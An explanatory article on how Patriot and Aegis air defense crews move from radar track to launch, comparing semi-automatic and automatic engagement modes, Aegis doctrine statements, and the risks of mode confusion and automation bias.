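# Engagement modes and mode confusion in air and missile defense systems

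## How does an air defense crew get from a radar track to a launch?

An air and missile defense system links radar, computers and missile launchers so that a crew can detect incoming aircraft and missiles and destroy them before they reach a city, base or ship. Examples include the US Army's land-based Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, which is carried on cruisers and destroyers. At least 89 armed forces use air defense systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

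The crews of both systems can choose an engagement mode, which determines which steps from threat selection to launch the computer takes without a further human order. In semi-automatic mode, the system selects and ranks targets but does not fire until an operator orders it to. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The choice of mode was relevant to the shootdowns of a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 by US Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

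The order of the steps is public, but much of the performance data is classified. The preface to the U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), an open manual on Patriot units, refers readers to a classified companion for the system's capabilities.

### Where the crew sits

The battery is the smallest unit that can fight with the Patriot system. It has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, a mobile shelter where a tactical control officer and a small crew work at consoles. Batteries normally fight together as a battalion. A tactical director oversees their fire from the battalion's own shelter, the information and coordination central. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes an Air Force controlling authority above the battalion. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

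On an Aegis ship, the equivalent place is the combat information center, a compartment where watchstanders follow radar, radio and data-link information on consoles and large displays. The captain, or a tactical action officer to whom the captain has delegated the decision, gives the order to fire from there. They all work in one room, while their Patriot counterparts are spread over several shelters, often many kilometers apart.

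### From an echo to a track

The U.S. Army's general manual on air and missile defense (2020) divides an engagement into six actions: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The other services use different words for much the same actions.

When an unknown object enters the radar's coverage, it reflects the radar's pulses. Software separates the possible echo from noise and clutter, faster than any person could by hand. But people influence what the radar can detect by choosing beforehand where it stands, which way it faces (Patriot's radar covers a sector, not the full circle) and whether it transmits at all.

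A single radar echo is a detection. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine common to all the US services, a detection becomes a track after software or an operator has evaluated it. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position and motion. The software links successive echoes, calculates speed, height and heading, and sends the track to other units over a data link. An operator can compare the track with other radars' reports or ask a neighboring unit about it.

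Tracking mistakes carry over into the later steps of an engagement. Software can merge two aircraft into one track, split one aircraft into two tracks, or create a track from interference when no object is there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want units to resolve ambiguities in tracks before they fire, within the time the attack allows.

### What is it, and whose is it?

Classification means judging what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. Identification means judging whether it is friendly, hostile or unknown. The published manuals do not separate the two very strictly. The U.S. Army treats classification as a task within identification and includes nationality among the features that classification should establish, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff also use "classification" for the friendly or hostile label itself. The distinction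 still matters because the two judgments depend on different evidence. Speed and flight path are good evidence of whether an object is a ballistic missile but very weak evidence of whether a jet belongs to an ally.

The computer classifies a track by comparing its measured behavior with stored criteria. This works well for objects that behave typically. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators must handle those, if they have the time and expertise. A related task, discrimination, separates real objects of interest from decoys and other phenomena.

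The best-known identification tool is IFF (identification friend or foe). The ground station or ship sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer with a valid code. A valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder can fail, its crew can load the wrong code or switch it off, and a civilian or neutral aircraft may carry no military equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to specify where aircraft turn their IFF on and off, and how to bring home aircraft that cannot identify themselves. They also warn that many small friendly drones have no IFF and look the same as hostile ones.

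Crews may also have evidence from a pilot who sees the object, a controller who matches a radio position report to the track, or sensors that recognize an aircraft type without its cooperation. Procedural identification uses compliance with airspace rules. An aircraft that keeps to an agreed corridor, height and time counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. A damaged friendly aircraft taking the shortest way home could therefore be classed as hostile.

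Both Patriot and Aegis can apply such criteria automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that automatic identification lightens the workload and saves time in a crowded sky, but list friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection of the enemy as risks. The operator adds information from outside the radar picture, such as a flight schedule, a radio call, or the knowledge that friendly jets are due back from a raid. In Hawley's account, this happens after the radar classifies the track and before the decision to fire.

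### Ranking, assignment, launch and abort

Once a track looks hostile, the computer estimates its target and where and when it will strike. It can then rank the track against others and propose a launcher, a missile and, if the missile needs one, a supporting sensor. An operator may change the order. For example, the operator may fire first at the track due to arrive third because it threatens a hospital, or because the battery has few missiles left and the two arriving sooner will land in empty desert.

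The engagement mode has its most visible effect at launch. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until a person authorizes the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Aegis crews can set up something similar with doctrine statements, which are if-then rules they activate in advance.

An operator can sometimes stop a missile after launch. Patriot's ground radar supports its missiles in flight, and Hawley notes that an operator can abort one on its way to the target. Other missiles, such as the shoulder-fired Stinger, guide themselves after firing. Under US fire control orders, "cease fire" stops further shots at a track but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to destroy those missiles if it can. An abort helps only if someone learns of a mistake during the flight, which may last well under a minute.

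Afterwards, the crew and the computer assess whether the target survived. If there is time, they can fire one missile, check the result and fire again. If there is not, one Army method is to launch a salvo of two missiles almost together, which uses more ammunition and leaves no pause to check the first missile's result.

### How much time there is

The time for all this depends on where the radar first holds the object and how fast the object closes. Let *D* be the distance of the first firm track from the defended place, *K* the distance by which the interceptor must hit (the Army's "keep-out range"), *v* the speed of the threat and *u* the average speed of the interceptor. If the launcher stands at the defended place, and the threat flies straight at it, the time available before launch is

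*T* = (*D* − *K*) / *v* − *K* / *u*.

The table applies this with *K* = 20 km and *u* = 1 km per second. All the inputs are round numbers for illustration, not figures for any actual radar or missile.

| Threat | First track | Speed | Time before launch | What is hard to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at medium height | 100 km | 0.25 km/s | 300 seconds | Whose it is |
| Low cruise missile | 42 km | 0.25 km/s | 68 seconds | Whether it is a missile or a low-flying aircraft |
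| Ballistic missile | 100 km | 1.5 km/s | 33 seconds | Whether the track is real, and which object carries the warhead |
| Anti-radiation missile | 50 km | 0.7 km/s | 23 seconds | Whether it is a missile or an aircraft flying toward the radar |

Crews have the most time to decide about aircraft, but also the most doubt about their identity, because friendly, hostile and civilian aircraft share the sky and may fly at similar speeds. Waiting can be dangerous, but it can also give the crew more evidence, because an approaching aircraft may turn away.

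A cruise missile flies no faster than many jets, but it can fly so low that the curve of the earth hides it from radar. A radar antenna 10 m above smooth ground can detect an object at a height of 50 m only within about 42 km (4.12 × (√10 + √50)). Hills shorten that range. Cruise missiles can also come from any direction, so a radar that faces one way can miss them.

The U.S. Army lists a small radar echo, high final speed and short warning among the reasons ballistic missiles are hard to stop. After its motor burns out, a simple ballistic missile follows a path determined largely by gravity and drag, so a computer can predict where it will land. No friendly aircraft flies such a path, so if the crew's system has correctly classified a track as a ballistic missile, there is little doubt that it is hostile. The decision to fire therefore depends almost entirely on the classification, and there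 is hardly time to check it. Satellites can give the crew some more time by warning of a launch and directing the radar toward the missile. Hawley is generally wary of automatic fire but holds that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for humans to participate directly in each step.

An anti-radiation missile homes on radar emissions, so it threatens the battery itself. Aircraft usually launch these missiles, and a crew may have to decide within seconds whether a fast track descending toward it is the missile or the aircraft. Switching off the radar may deprive the missile of its signal, but the crew also loses its own radar picture of the attack.

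Attackers can combine these weapons so that several kinds arrive together from different directions. The same few operators must then simultaneously handle a slow aircraft that is hard to identify and a fast missile that is fairly easy to identify. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School study, models this problem by dividing the time available to respond to a threat among the steps of the engagement. Its simulations range from human decision making in a low-stress scenario to full automation in a high-stress one.

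Commanders also demand less proof of a track's identity when time is short. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that if many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, and may be carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to act on weaker identification and run a higher risk of friendly fire.

### What the machine will do, what the crew may do, and who may permit it

The engagement mode describes only the machine's behavior. Whether a shot is allowed is a separate matter.

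Rules of engagement are orders from a competent military authority on when, and within what limits, forces may start or continue combat. In air defense a commander tightens or loosens them with a weapons control status, which has three levels:

- Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at any track that they have not identified as friendly.
- Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at tracks that they have identified as hostile.
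- Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order.

A crew may therefore fire on an unknown track under weapons free but not under weapons tight. It may fire in self-defense at every level. It is less clear whether self-defense covers forces outside the unit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include other US forces in the vicinity, whereas the U.S. Air Force cautions in its doctrine that self-defense may or may not extend to others, depending on the instructions for the operation.

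Engagement authority is the right to order or permit a shot, and it is held at a stated level of command. In a US joint operation it starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defense commander, who may delegate it further. The officer who commands a Patriot unit therefore might not hold it. Army officers keep command of their batteries, but the area air defense commander controls the batteries' fires because the missiles fly through airspace that other services use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also distinguish engagement authority from commit authority, which is the right to order a unit to prepare for a shot, for instance by tracking and targeting an object, but not to fire.

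A battery's engagement mode may not match its crew's authority to fire. In semi-automatic mode, a crew authorized to fire at a track may still decline. In automatic mode, the battery may launch at a track the crew had no permission to engage, because rules of engagement are instructions to people. Those rules limit the battery only if someone has built them into its settings, withheld its launchers, or is ready to stop the launch.

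### The operator as supervisor

In automatic mode, the crew's work is supervisory control, meaning the machine acts while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Bode and Watts describe the history of air defense as a shift from active control toward passive supervision.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley uses a related term, "automation misuse," for unwarranted trust in automation and over-reliance on it.

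Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode but it is actually in another, so an action has an effect the operator did not expect. An operator who distrusts the computer's tracks can make this mistake as easily as one who accepts them all, because the mistake is about what the system will do next, not whether the tracks are accurate.

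## What do Patriot's engagement modes leave to the crew?

Two settings divide the work between a Patriot crew and the computer. The engagement mode determines which of them starts a shot, and the identification mode determines which of them labels a track friendly, hostile or unknown. Each setting has an automatic option and one that relies more on the operators, which makes four combinations.

The most detailed open description is in the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for battalion crews. It predates the upgrades that let Patriot engage ballistic missiles, so it describes a system for shooting down aircraft, and some details have probably changed since. In the manual, operators select the engagement mode that their unit's standing procedures prescribe.

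### How a track joins the queue

At the battery's two consoles, one operator starts and monitors engagements, while the other makes sure the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft. Both can see the to-be-engaged queue, a ranked list of tracks the battery may fire at. The computer maintains this queue in both engagement modes.

A track's identity and the weapons control status determine whether it can become a candidate for engagement. The crew sets the status with three switches marked hold, tight and free. If nobody presses one, the computer applies weapons tight. Unknown tracks become candidates only under weapons free. Hostile tracks are always candidates, but under weapons hold the system fires at them only if an operator orders it. The crew can also give part of the sky its own status, such as a hold area where friendly aircraft refuel.

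The computer then ranks the tracks, mainly by the priority (1 to 8) of the place each one threatens, and then by how quickly a missile could reach it. It also calculates how many seconds remain for a useful launch against each track. If fewer than 10 remain, the track moves ahead of others that threaten places of the same priority. The computer counts the battery itself as a place to defend only if someone has entered it on the list.

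### Who labels the track

In automatic identification mode, the computer scores each track, adding points for friendly behavior and subtracting points for hostile behavior. Every few seconds, it recalculates the score from the track's position, speed, IFF replies and any jamming. Designers fixed three sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert and war. The crew picks a set and enters the corridors and restricted zones that the computer uses.

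In manual identification mode, every track starts as unknown, and a person has to label it. But a valid answer to Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF query, makes a track a "true friend" in either identification mode.

An operator's label normally overrides the computer's. But in automatic identification mode, if an operator changes a track to "unknown", the computer treats this as removing the old label and classifies the track again. An operator who doubts a hostile label and marks the track unknown may therefore see the computer label it hostile again.

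The U.S. Army prefers automatic identification, partly because it is more consistent and leaves operators free to examine unusual tracks. This argument is reasonable if the crew has entered good criteria and actually examines those tracks.

### The four combinations

The table follows from the manual's rules for a single battery. It assumes that a launcher is ready and that no other unit has supplied a label or an order.

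| Identification and engagement | What the computer does | What the operators see | What the operators must do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, semi-automatic | Ranks eligible tracks | Mostly unknown tracks, and a queue of any that are eligible | Label tracks and order each shot | No launch |
| Automatic, semi-automatic | Labels tracks and ranks eligible ones | Labeled tracks, and a queue showing when each shot becomes worthwhile | Check labels and order each shot | No launch |
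| Manual, automatic | Ranks eligible tracks and fires | Mostly unknown tracks, and a queue showing when the system will fire | Label tracks and stop unwanted shots | No launch under weapons tight, but launches at unknown tracks under weapons free |
| Automatic, automatic | Labels tracks, ranks eligible ones and fires | Labeled tracks, and a queue showing when the system will fire | Check labels and stop unwanted shots | Launches at hostile tracks, and under weapons free at unknown ones too |

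With manual identification and automatic engagement, a person labels the tracks and the system fires. This is cautious under weapons tight, because the system can't fire at a track until someone labels it hostile. That label then works as the order to fire. Under weapons free, however, the system can fire at a track just because nobody has labeled it yet.

Suppose a friendly jet with a broken transponder flies home outside its corridor. With automatic identification, the system deducts points and might classify the jet as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who knows that a jet is due back can decline to fire. In automatic mode, the operator has to intervene before the system launches. With manual identification, the jet would stay unknown, which protects it from automatic fire under weapons tight but not under weapons free.

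Doing nothing in semi-automatic mode can also lead to deaths. If the track is a hostile bomber and the crew doesn't launch in time, the bomber reaches its target.

### One countdown with two meanings

The queue shows a release time in seconds beside each track. In semi-automatic mode, this is the time until a shot has a good chance of success, so the operator can fire when it reaches zero. In automatic mode, it is the time until the system fires. An operator who mistakes automatic mode for semi-automatic could therefore think they still have to order a launch when the system is about to fire on its own.

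The crew can set an override time of 0 to 30 seconds, which is how long a track must stay on the queue before the system fires automatically. A dash in front of the release time shows that only this delay is holding back the launch. At a setting of zero, the crew has no guaranteed time to review the track. A 30-second delay would use up nearly all of the 33 seconds available in the earlier illustration of a ballistic missile attack, and would exceed the 23 seconds available against an anti-radiation missile. The U.S. Army wants the system both to wait out the delay and to fire in time to protect the defended place, but the Army's public description gives no rule for cases where the system cannot do both.

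The display can also lag behind the computer. The computer reorders the queue every second, but the operator at the battery sees the new order only after pressing a switch. Until then, a blinking track number indicates that the displayed order is out of date. In automatic mode, the system follows the current order even when the screen shows an old one.

Some decisions that the operator makes in semi-automatic mode are not made in automatic mode unless the operator intervenes. For example, when the computer predicts that a hill will hide an aircraft before the missile arrives, it marks the track with an "M" but does not delay an automatic shot. The Army recommends that the operator use judgment and wait for a better opportunity. Automatic mode does, however, enforce limits on using scarce missiles against less important threats. In semi-automatic mode, the battalion's operators must remember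 to apply those limits themselves.

### Do ballistic missiles have their own mode?

In the 1987 manual, a single choice of engagement mode applies to the whole battery. Ten years later, the U.S. Army told crews defending against tactical ballistic missiles (TBMs) to fight in the "automatic TBM engagement mode", because they have so little time to decide once the system has classified a track as a TBM. Hawley uses a similar name, "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", for the setting of the batteries involved in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown.

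These names suggest that a crew could leave ballistic missile engagements on automatic while keeping aircraft engagements semi-automatic, but neither source describes the switch or display that would confirm this. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, list only one pair of engagement modes for Patriot. They also report that in some of the 2003 friendly fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. That is consistent with separate settings, but also with different batteries using different modes. The public evidence therefore favors a separate setting for ballistic missiles but doesn't prove it.

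If the settings are separate, classification matters even more, because how the computer classifies an object also determines whether the battery needs an order to fire at it. The battery would then fire automatically at a false ballistic missile track even if the crew had chosen to approve every shot at an aircraft.

Patriot also has a ballistic missile surveillance mode, which is easy to confuse with this one. It changes how the radar searches and shortens its detection range for aircraft, but it does not determine who orders a shot. The 1997 manual recommends the surveillance mode for at least two-thirds of the batteries in a battalion whose mission is to protect particular places.

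### What stops a shot

Before launch, an operator can use the cease fire, engage hold or hold fire command to stop the system from processing a track further. Changing the track's identity to friendly has the same effect. The word "hold" could cause confusion because engage hold and hold fire apply to a track, whereas weapons hold is a status for the whole battery or an area of sky.

The computer issues some of these commands itself. When one battery launches, the battalion's computer sends a cease-fire message to other batteries tracking the same target, so they don't waste missiles on it. A cease-fire message on the screen therefore doesn't mean anyone thinks the track is friendly.

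Just before launch, the system makes a last IFF check. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot and classifies the track as a true friend. A reply to the less secure Modes 1 or 3A places an engage hold on the track. This check protects friendly aircraft even if the crew is not paying attention, but only if the aircraft's transponders work. If the battery's own IFF equipment is unavailable, the system skips the check and continues the engagement.

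After launch, a hold fire order still requires the missile to be destroyed, but a cease fire order does not. A much cruder method is to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroys all of the battery's missiles in flight but also ends the radar's search, tracking and IFF queries, leaving the battery unable to detect a real attack.

Dropping a track does not reliably stop a shot. It deletes the battery's information about the target, but the radar will probably detect the target again if it is still within the search area. If other batteries have kept tracking the target, the battalion then sends its identity and history back to the battery.

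If the crew does nothing after the first missile, the system may also launch a second. If neither the computer nor an operator has determined within a set time whether the target survived, the computer records a miss and considers the target for engagement again. In automatic mode, it can then engage the target without a new order.

### Launchers on standby

Even in automatic mode, Patriot needs an available launcher. The conditions for a launch are roughly:

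*eligible track* + *ready launcher* + (*automatic mode* or *an operator's order*).

The first safeguard is a key at the launcher with local and remote positions. Once the commander authorizes it, soldiers there turn the key to remote and then have one minute to get at least 90 meters away. From then on, the engagement control station controls the launcher.

A launcher can also be on standby or ready. According to Hawley, after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot. The radar and computer could keep working, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

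This arrangement lets people veto a shot, but it also changes what bringing a launcher to ready does. In semi-automatic mode, someone still has to order the shot after the launcher is ready. In automatic mode, if an eligible track is already in the queue, bringing the launcher to ready starts the shot, as happened in April 2003 after the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Standby is therefore safe only while everyone who can order a change of launcher status knows the engagement mode.

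### Battalion control and lost contact

The battalion's shelter has its own queue, based on tracks from up to six Patriot batteries. The battalion starts the engagements under centralized control, and the batteries start their own under decentralized control. The battalion's computer can fire a battery's missiles automatically only if the battery is in automatic mode and under centralized control.

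In semi-automatic mode, an order from the battalion produces an alert on the battery's console. The operator there acknowledges it, which selects the track, and then presses the engage switch. The two people involved in the shot are in different shelters and have slightly different information, because the battalion cannot see which tracks are on a battery's own queue or in what order.

The U.S. Army is less clear about a command called "process for engagement", which the battalion uses to mark a target for a later shot. According to one passage, the battery's operator still has to press the engage switch, but according to another, the battery's computer fires at the proper time "without further operator action" in either engagement mode. That phrase may refer only to the battalion's operators, so it is unclear whether the battery's crew always makes the final decision to fire in semi-automatic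 mode.

The battalion can also change a battery's weapons control status remotely. The battery's computer accepts the change automatically and reports it back. This matters in automatic mode because a change from tight to free makes unknown tracks eligible for fire without any action by the battery's crew.

By 1997, the U.S. Army was describing a similar principle, "management by exception", for the whole chain of command. Controllers step in to prevent prohibited engagements rather than direct every one. If a battery is also in automatic mode, both its crew and the controllers above it may be waiting for a reason to intervene, and the battery fires if neither finds one in time.

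If jamming cuts the link to the battalion, or the battalion's shelter moves or is destroyed, the batteries can connect directly to each other. They exchange track positions, engagement decisions and weapon assignments, and can still work together to locate jammers. But they lose the battalion's help in resolving conflicts over a track's identity. The 1987 manual describes this switch as a change of data links and does not mention a change of engagement mode.

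When a battery has also lost contact with neighboring units, it is in what US joint doctrine calls autonomous operation. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for controlling its weapons and engaging hostile targets, at the point when the crew has the least outside information.

### Safeguard and the missing middle

Hawley once asked a systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said his colleagues had adapted it from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. After someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer ran the battle largely on its own.

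Hawley considers this reasonable for Safeguard, which was to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. There was little else there to hit by mistake, and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft fly and the computer has more chances to misclassify a track. Hawley thinks the Army did not fully grasp what this difference meant for automatic fire.

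The evidence for this ancestry is one engineer's remark, which Hawley recounted decades later. Hawley's main criticism, which does not depend on that remark, is that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", meaning places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it is running.

The 1987 manual gives some grounds to object that operators can do more than turn automatic fire on or off. They can change identification criteria, weapons control areas and the override time during operations. For instance, they could allow automatic fire over one valley and forbid it over the next.

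Still, most of these controls apply to a whole area or class of tracks, so the crew has to foresee the problem and change the settings in time. For a single doubtful track, the crew can change its label, block the shot or let it proceed. The computer seems to have no way to flag a doubtful track and wait for an operator's decision. For example, it could fire automatically at a ballistic missile that two radars had tracked, but wait for an operator if only one radar had tracked it. Hawley's criticism is strongest on this point, because an operator's judgment would help most with unusual tracks, and the automatic mode doesn't require it for them.

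### Later software and IBCS

In 2024, Kahn and colleagues still described Patriot as having two identification modes and two engagement modes. This suggests that the basic division has lasted, but their comparison is too general to show how the current software handles override times, ballistic missiles or a change in launcher status.

The Army's newer Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) changes how crews are arranged. It replaces Patriot's own control stations with common ones and connects radars and launchers over a shared network, so a crew can fire a launcher using data from another unit's radar. The Patriot manuals of 1987 and 1997 predate IBCS, so they don't cover its engagement modes, including whether a crew sets the mode for a battery, a type of threat or an individual launcher.

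## How do Aegis ships decide what may fire without a further order?

Aegis crews use doctrine statements, which are if-then rules for how the system treats tracks with specified properties. These let a crew set a different degree of automation for each kind of track, rather than one engagement mode for the whole ship. For example, one statement might let the ship fire without a further order at fast objects approaching from the north, while a person still has to order every other shot.

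The Navy automated this work because people had become too slow for it. Just after the Second World War, crews coordinated their ships' radars and weapons by hand. Once radar began to direct anti-aircraft weapons, only computers could do the calculations that connected the two (Young, *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, 1992). Anti-ship missiles then became so fast that the crew was the weak point of the defense, according to Calfee's *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (2003). Calfee, a Navy lieutenant, interviewed air defense instructors and simulated a cruiser's watch team. The Navy deployed its first Aegis cruiser in 1983.

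### How a crew writes the rules

An operator enters doctrine statements at a console, and the command and decision element, one of the main computer systems in Aegis, applies them to the tracks. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, lists the properties that a statement can refer to:

- position, such as range, bearing and altitude
- motion, such as speed, course, whether the object is inbound, and how close it will pass
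- identity
- the reply to an IFF query
- category, meaning air, surface or subsurface

Montgomery, a Navy commander, took this list from a 1987 engineering article, so current ships may offer more choices.

Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region, then writes some general statements and some for particular threats. The crew should update them when the ship moves to another region, because a speed threshold that separates missiles from air traffic in one sea may not do so in another. Statements also set which sectors the radar concentrates on, so a badly chosen one could affect what the ship detects as well as what it fires at.

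A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires one volume to explain what the system can and cannot do, to help crews develop their ship's doctrine. The manuals must also cover "doctrine management", which crews use to adjust the system's automatic reactions to threats.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a weapon. Aegis is a partial exception, because crews can rewrite their rules at sea. But they can use only the properties that the designers made available, and they can't change how the software combines statements.

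### Manual operation, Auto SM and Auto-Special

In manual operation, people evaluate a track, assign its identity and order the shot. "Manual" describes only these decisions, since the computer still tracks the target and helps guide the missile.

Aegis crews can use a doctrine called Auto SM for semi-automatic operation, in which a person still has to fire. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main anti-aircraft missile. The word "auto" is misleading because an officer might expect the ship to fire on its own.

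Published accounts disagree about how much Auto SM does. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system identifies threatening targets and notifies the users, who then engage them manually. Calfee describes more automation, with the missile system made ready so that the operator only has to press the fire button. The difference affects the operator's judgment, because working through several steps gives an operator more chances to notice that something is wrong than pressing one button does.

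Auto-Special is the doctrine under which the ship fires at qualifying tracks without a further human action. A person can still halt the engagement.

According to Kahn and colleagues, a person fires under Auto SM and the system fires under Auto-Special. Calfee groups both under "weapons doctrine", which either prepares an engagement up to the fire button or completes it, depending on what the crew has specified. The two accounts are not independent, because Kahn and colleagues cite Calfee and a 1991 Navy training manual for their description of Aegis. Both accounts clearly distinguish preparing a shot from firing it, but the exact steps each doctrine automates are unclear.

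A ship can have both kinds of statement active at once. It might use Auto-Special for objects that behave like sea-skimming missiles, Auto SM for fast aircraft at medium height, and manual operation for everything else. The mode then depends on the track rather than the ship, so the crew has to ask which statement, if any, covers a particular track.

### The doctrines that don't fire

Three other kinds of doctrine do not launch anything, but they can influence what the weapons doctrines do.

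IFF doctrine automatically queries aircraft within ranges and bearings that the crew has chosen, so an operator does not have to select each one by hand.

Identification doctrine assigns an identity to tracks that meet the crew's criteria. Calfee writes that crews typically use it to pick out neutral aircraft such as airliners, whose height, speed and course are fairly predictable. Kahn and colleagues describe it as also able to label a track hostile. If doctrine can do that, two statements that each look reasonable on their own might together produce a shot that no one has considered. The first would label a track hostile because of its speed and course, and the second, under Auto-Special, would fire at hostile tracks within a certain range.

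Drop-track doctrine removes tracks that are probably false, such as echoes from bad weather. Kahn and colleagues write that it takes them off the user's display, and Calfee writes that it also reduces the number of tracks the weapon system has to process. If the doctrine changes only the display, the computer may still hold a track that the crew can no longer see. If it also removes the track from processing, neither the crew nor the computer has a track for a wrongly dropped missile. Either outcome could do harm, and a crew would need to look for each in a different way.

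### A worked example

The following statement is an illustration with made-up numbers. It does not come from any ship.

*If an air track is between bearings 000° and 090°, is within 20 nautical miles, is flying faster than 500 knots, and has given no valid IFF reply, then fire at it.*

Suppose the crew activates this statement under Auto-Special, and the radar holds three tracks.

| Track | Bearing | Range | Speed | Valid IFF reply | Result |
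|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 030° | 15 nautical miles | 600 knots | No | The ship fires |
| B | 060° | 12 nautical miles | 540 knots | Yes | No shot, because of the IFF reply |
| C | 100° | 10 nautical miles | 650 knots | No | No shot, because the track is outside the sector |

Track A would meet all four conditions whether it was a cruise missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. An operator might know from a radio call that the jet was coming back, but the statement has no condition for radio calls.

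At 600 knots, or 10 nautical miles a minute, track A would take two minutes to fly from the edge of the 20-mile zone to the ship. The crew may not have those two minutes to think, because the ship may fire soon after the track crosses the edge. Anyone who wants to prevent a mistake should therefore examine the track before it reaches the edge.

Track C is the closest and fastest of the three, but the ship does not fire at it automatically because its bearing is 10 degrees outside the sector. Someone has to notice the track and order a shot.

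If the crew added a second statement under Auto SM, with the same limits but covering all bearings, the system would prepare a shot at track C and leave the decision to fire to an operator. It would still not engage track B. Track A would now meet both statements, one that allows the system to fire automatically and one that requires an operator's decision. It isn't clear from the published descriptions of Aegis which statement would take precedence.

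The crew could also make the first statement stricter, for instance by requiring the track to be below 300 feet. This would protect a friendly jet at 10,000 feet, but the ship would no longer fire automatically at a missile diving from that height. Each condition added with "and" makes a mistaken shot less likely but makes it more likely that the ship will fail to fire automatically at a real missile.

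People usually judge tracks differently from a doctrine statement, which applies the same limits until someone changes them. The watchstanders in Calfee's simulation add up weighted evidence, including an aircraft's altitude, speed, radar emissions, point of origin and response to radio warnings. They label a track hostile once the total reaches a threshold, which is 600 points at the lowest threat level and 450 at the highest. Calfee chose these values for a model and did not measure them in real crews, but the model plausibly reflects how people let strong evidence make up for weak evidence, and accept less evidence when they expect an attack. A doctrine statement's fixed limits protect against a nervous crew's misjudgments, but they can't adjust to a fact that nobody anticipated.

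### Who activates a statement, and what holds fire

In Calfee's description of a cruiser's combat information center, the combat systems coordinator enters, activates and deactivates the statements, and also monitors the equipment and leads the repair of some of it. For a manual shot, the tactical action officer decides, the anti-air warfare coordinator passes on the authorization, and the missile systems supervisor fires. Under Auto-Special, the combat systems coordinator may have taken the last human action before a launch, perhaps hours earlier.

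Although the coordinator activates Auto-Special statements, Montgomery reports a strong Navy norm that a human, specifically the commanding officer, should decide whether to use lethal force. Activating a statement amounts to ordering shots in advance at tracks that do not exist yet, so by that norm the captain should approve the statement before the coordinator activates it. Public accounts describe how crews enter statements in more detail than how captains approve them.

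Those accounts also give little detail on how the crew sees which statements are active. Calfee's simulation, a training tool, has a pop-up window for the Auto-Special settings, but a ship's console may not. An officer taking over the watch would need to see every active statement and the tracks it currently covers. With only a list of statements, the officer would have to compare each one with each track mentally. Ideally, the display would also warn when a track was about to qualify for automatic fire.

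Montgomery describes two ways the Navy holds fire. Crews can write the statements so that the system stops before the engagement. Ships also have a fire inhibit switch, a physical switch with a key that enables or disables the vertical missile launchers. When the launchers are disabled, even a badly written statement can't cause them to launch a missile, whether or not anyone has found the mistake.

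Aegis may have the same weakness as Patriot launchers on standby. If a track already meets an active Auto-Special statement, someone who turns the key only to ready the ship could release a missile. The public record does not make clear whether Aegis would fire immediately or first evaluate the track again. The safe practice is to check the active statements before turning the key.

According to Montgomery, the Navy does not operate Aegis without a human in the process, and these barriers make it a semi-automatic system in practice. Auto-Special is therefore better evidence of a ship's capabilities than of its normal operation. People also decided to fire when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and when USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2024, the two best-known mistaken shootdowns by Aegis cruisers.

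### How this differs from Patriot

In the late 1960s, Montgomery recounts, the Department of Defense studied whether the Army and Navy could combine the projects that became Patriot and Aegis. It concluded that full commonality was impractical, and the services developed their systems separately.

Kahn and colleagues pair Auto SM with Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and Auto-Special with Patriot's automatic mode. The pairing is fair for a single track, because both modes in the first pair require the operator to act and both modes in the second do not. It is less accurate for a whole ship or battery, as the comparison below shows.

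| | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew sets | A collection of doctrine statements | An engagement mode and an identification mode |
| What the choice applies to | Tracks that meet a statement's conditions | The battery, possibly with a separate setting for ballistic missiles |
| How the computer labels a track | If-then rules that the crew writes | A score based on point values that the designers fixed |
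| What can block a launch physically | The fire inhibit switch | The key at the launcher |
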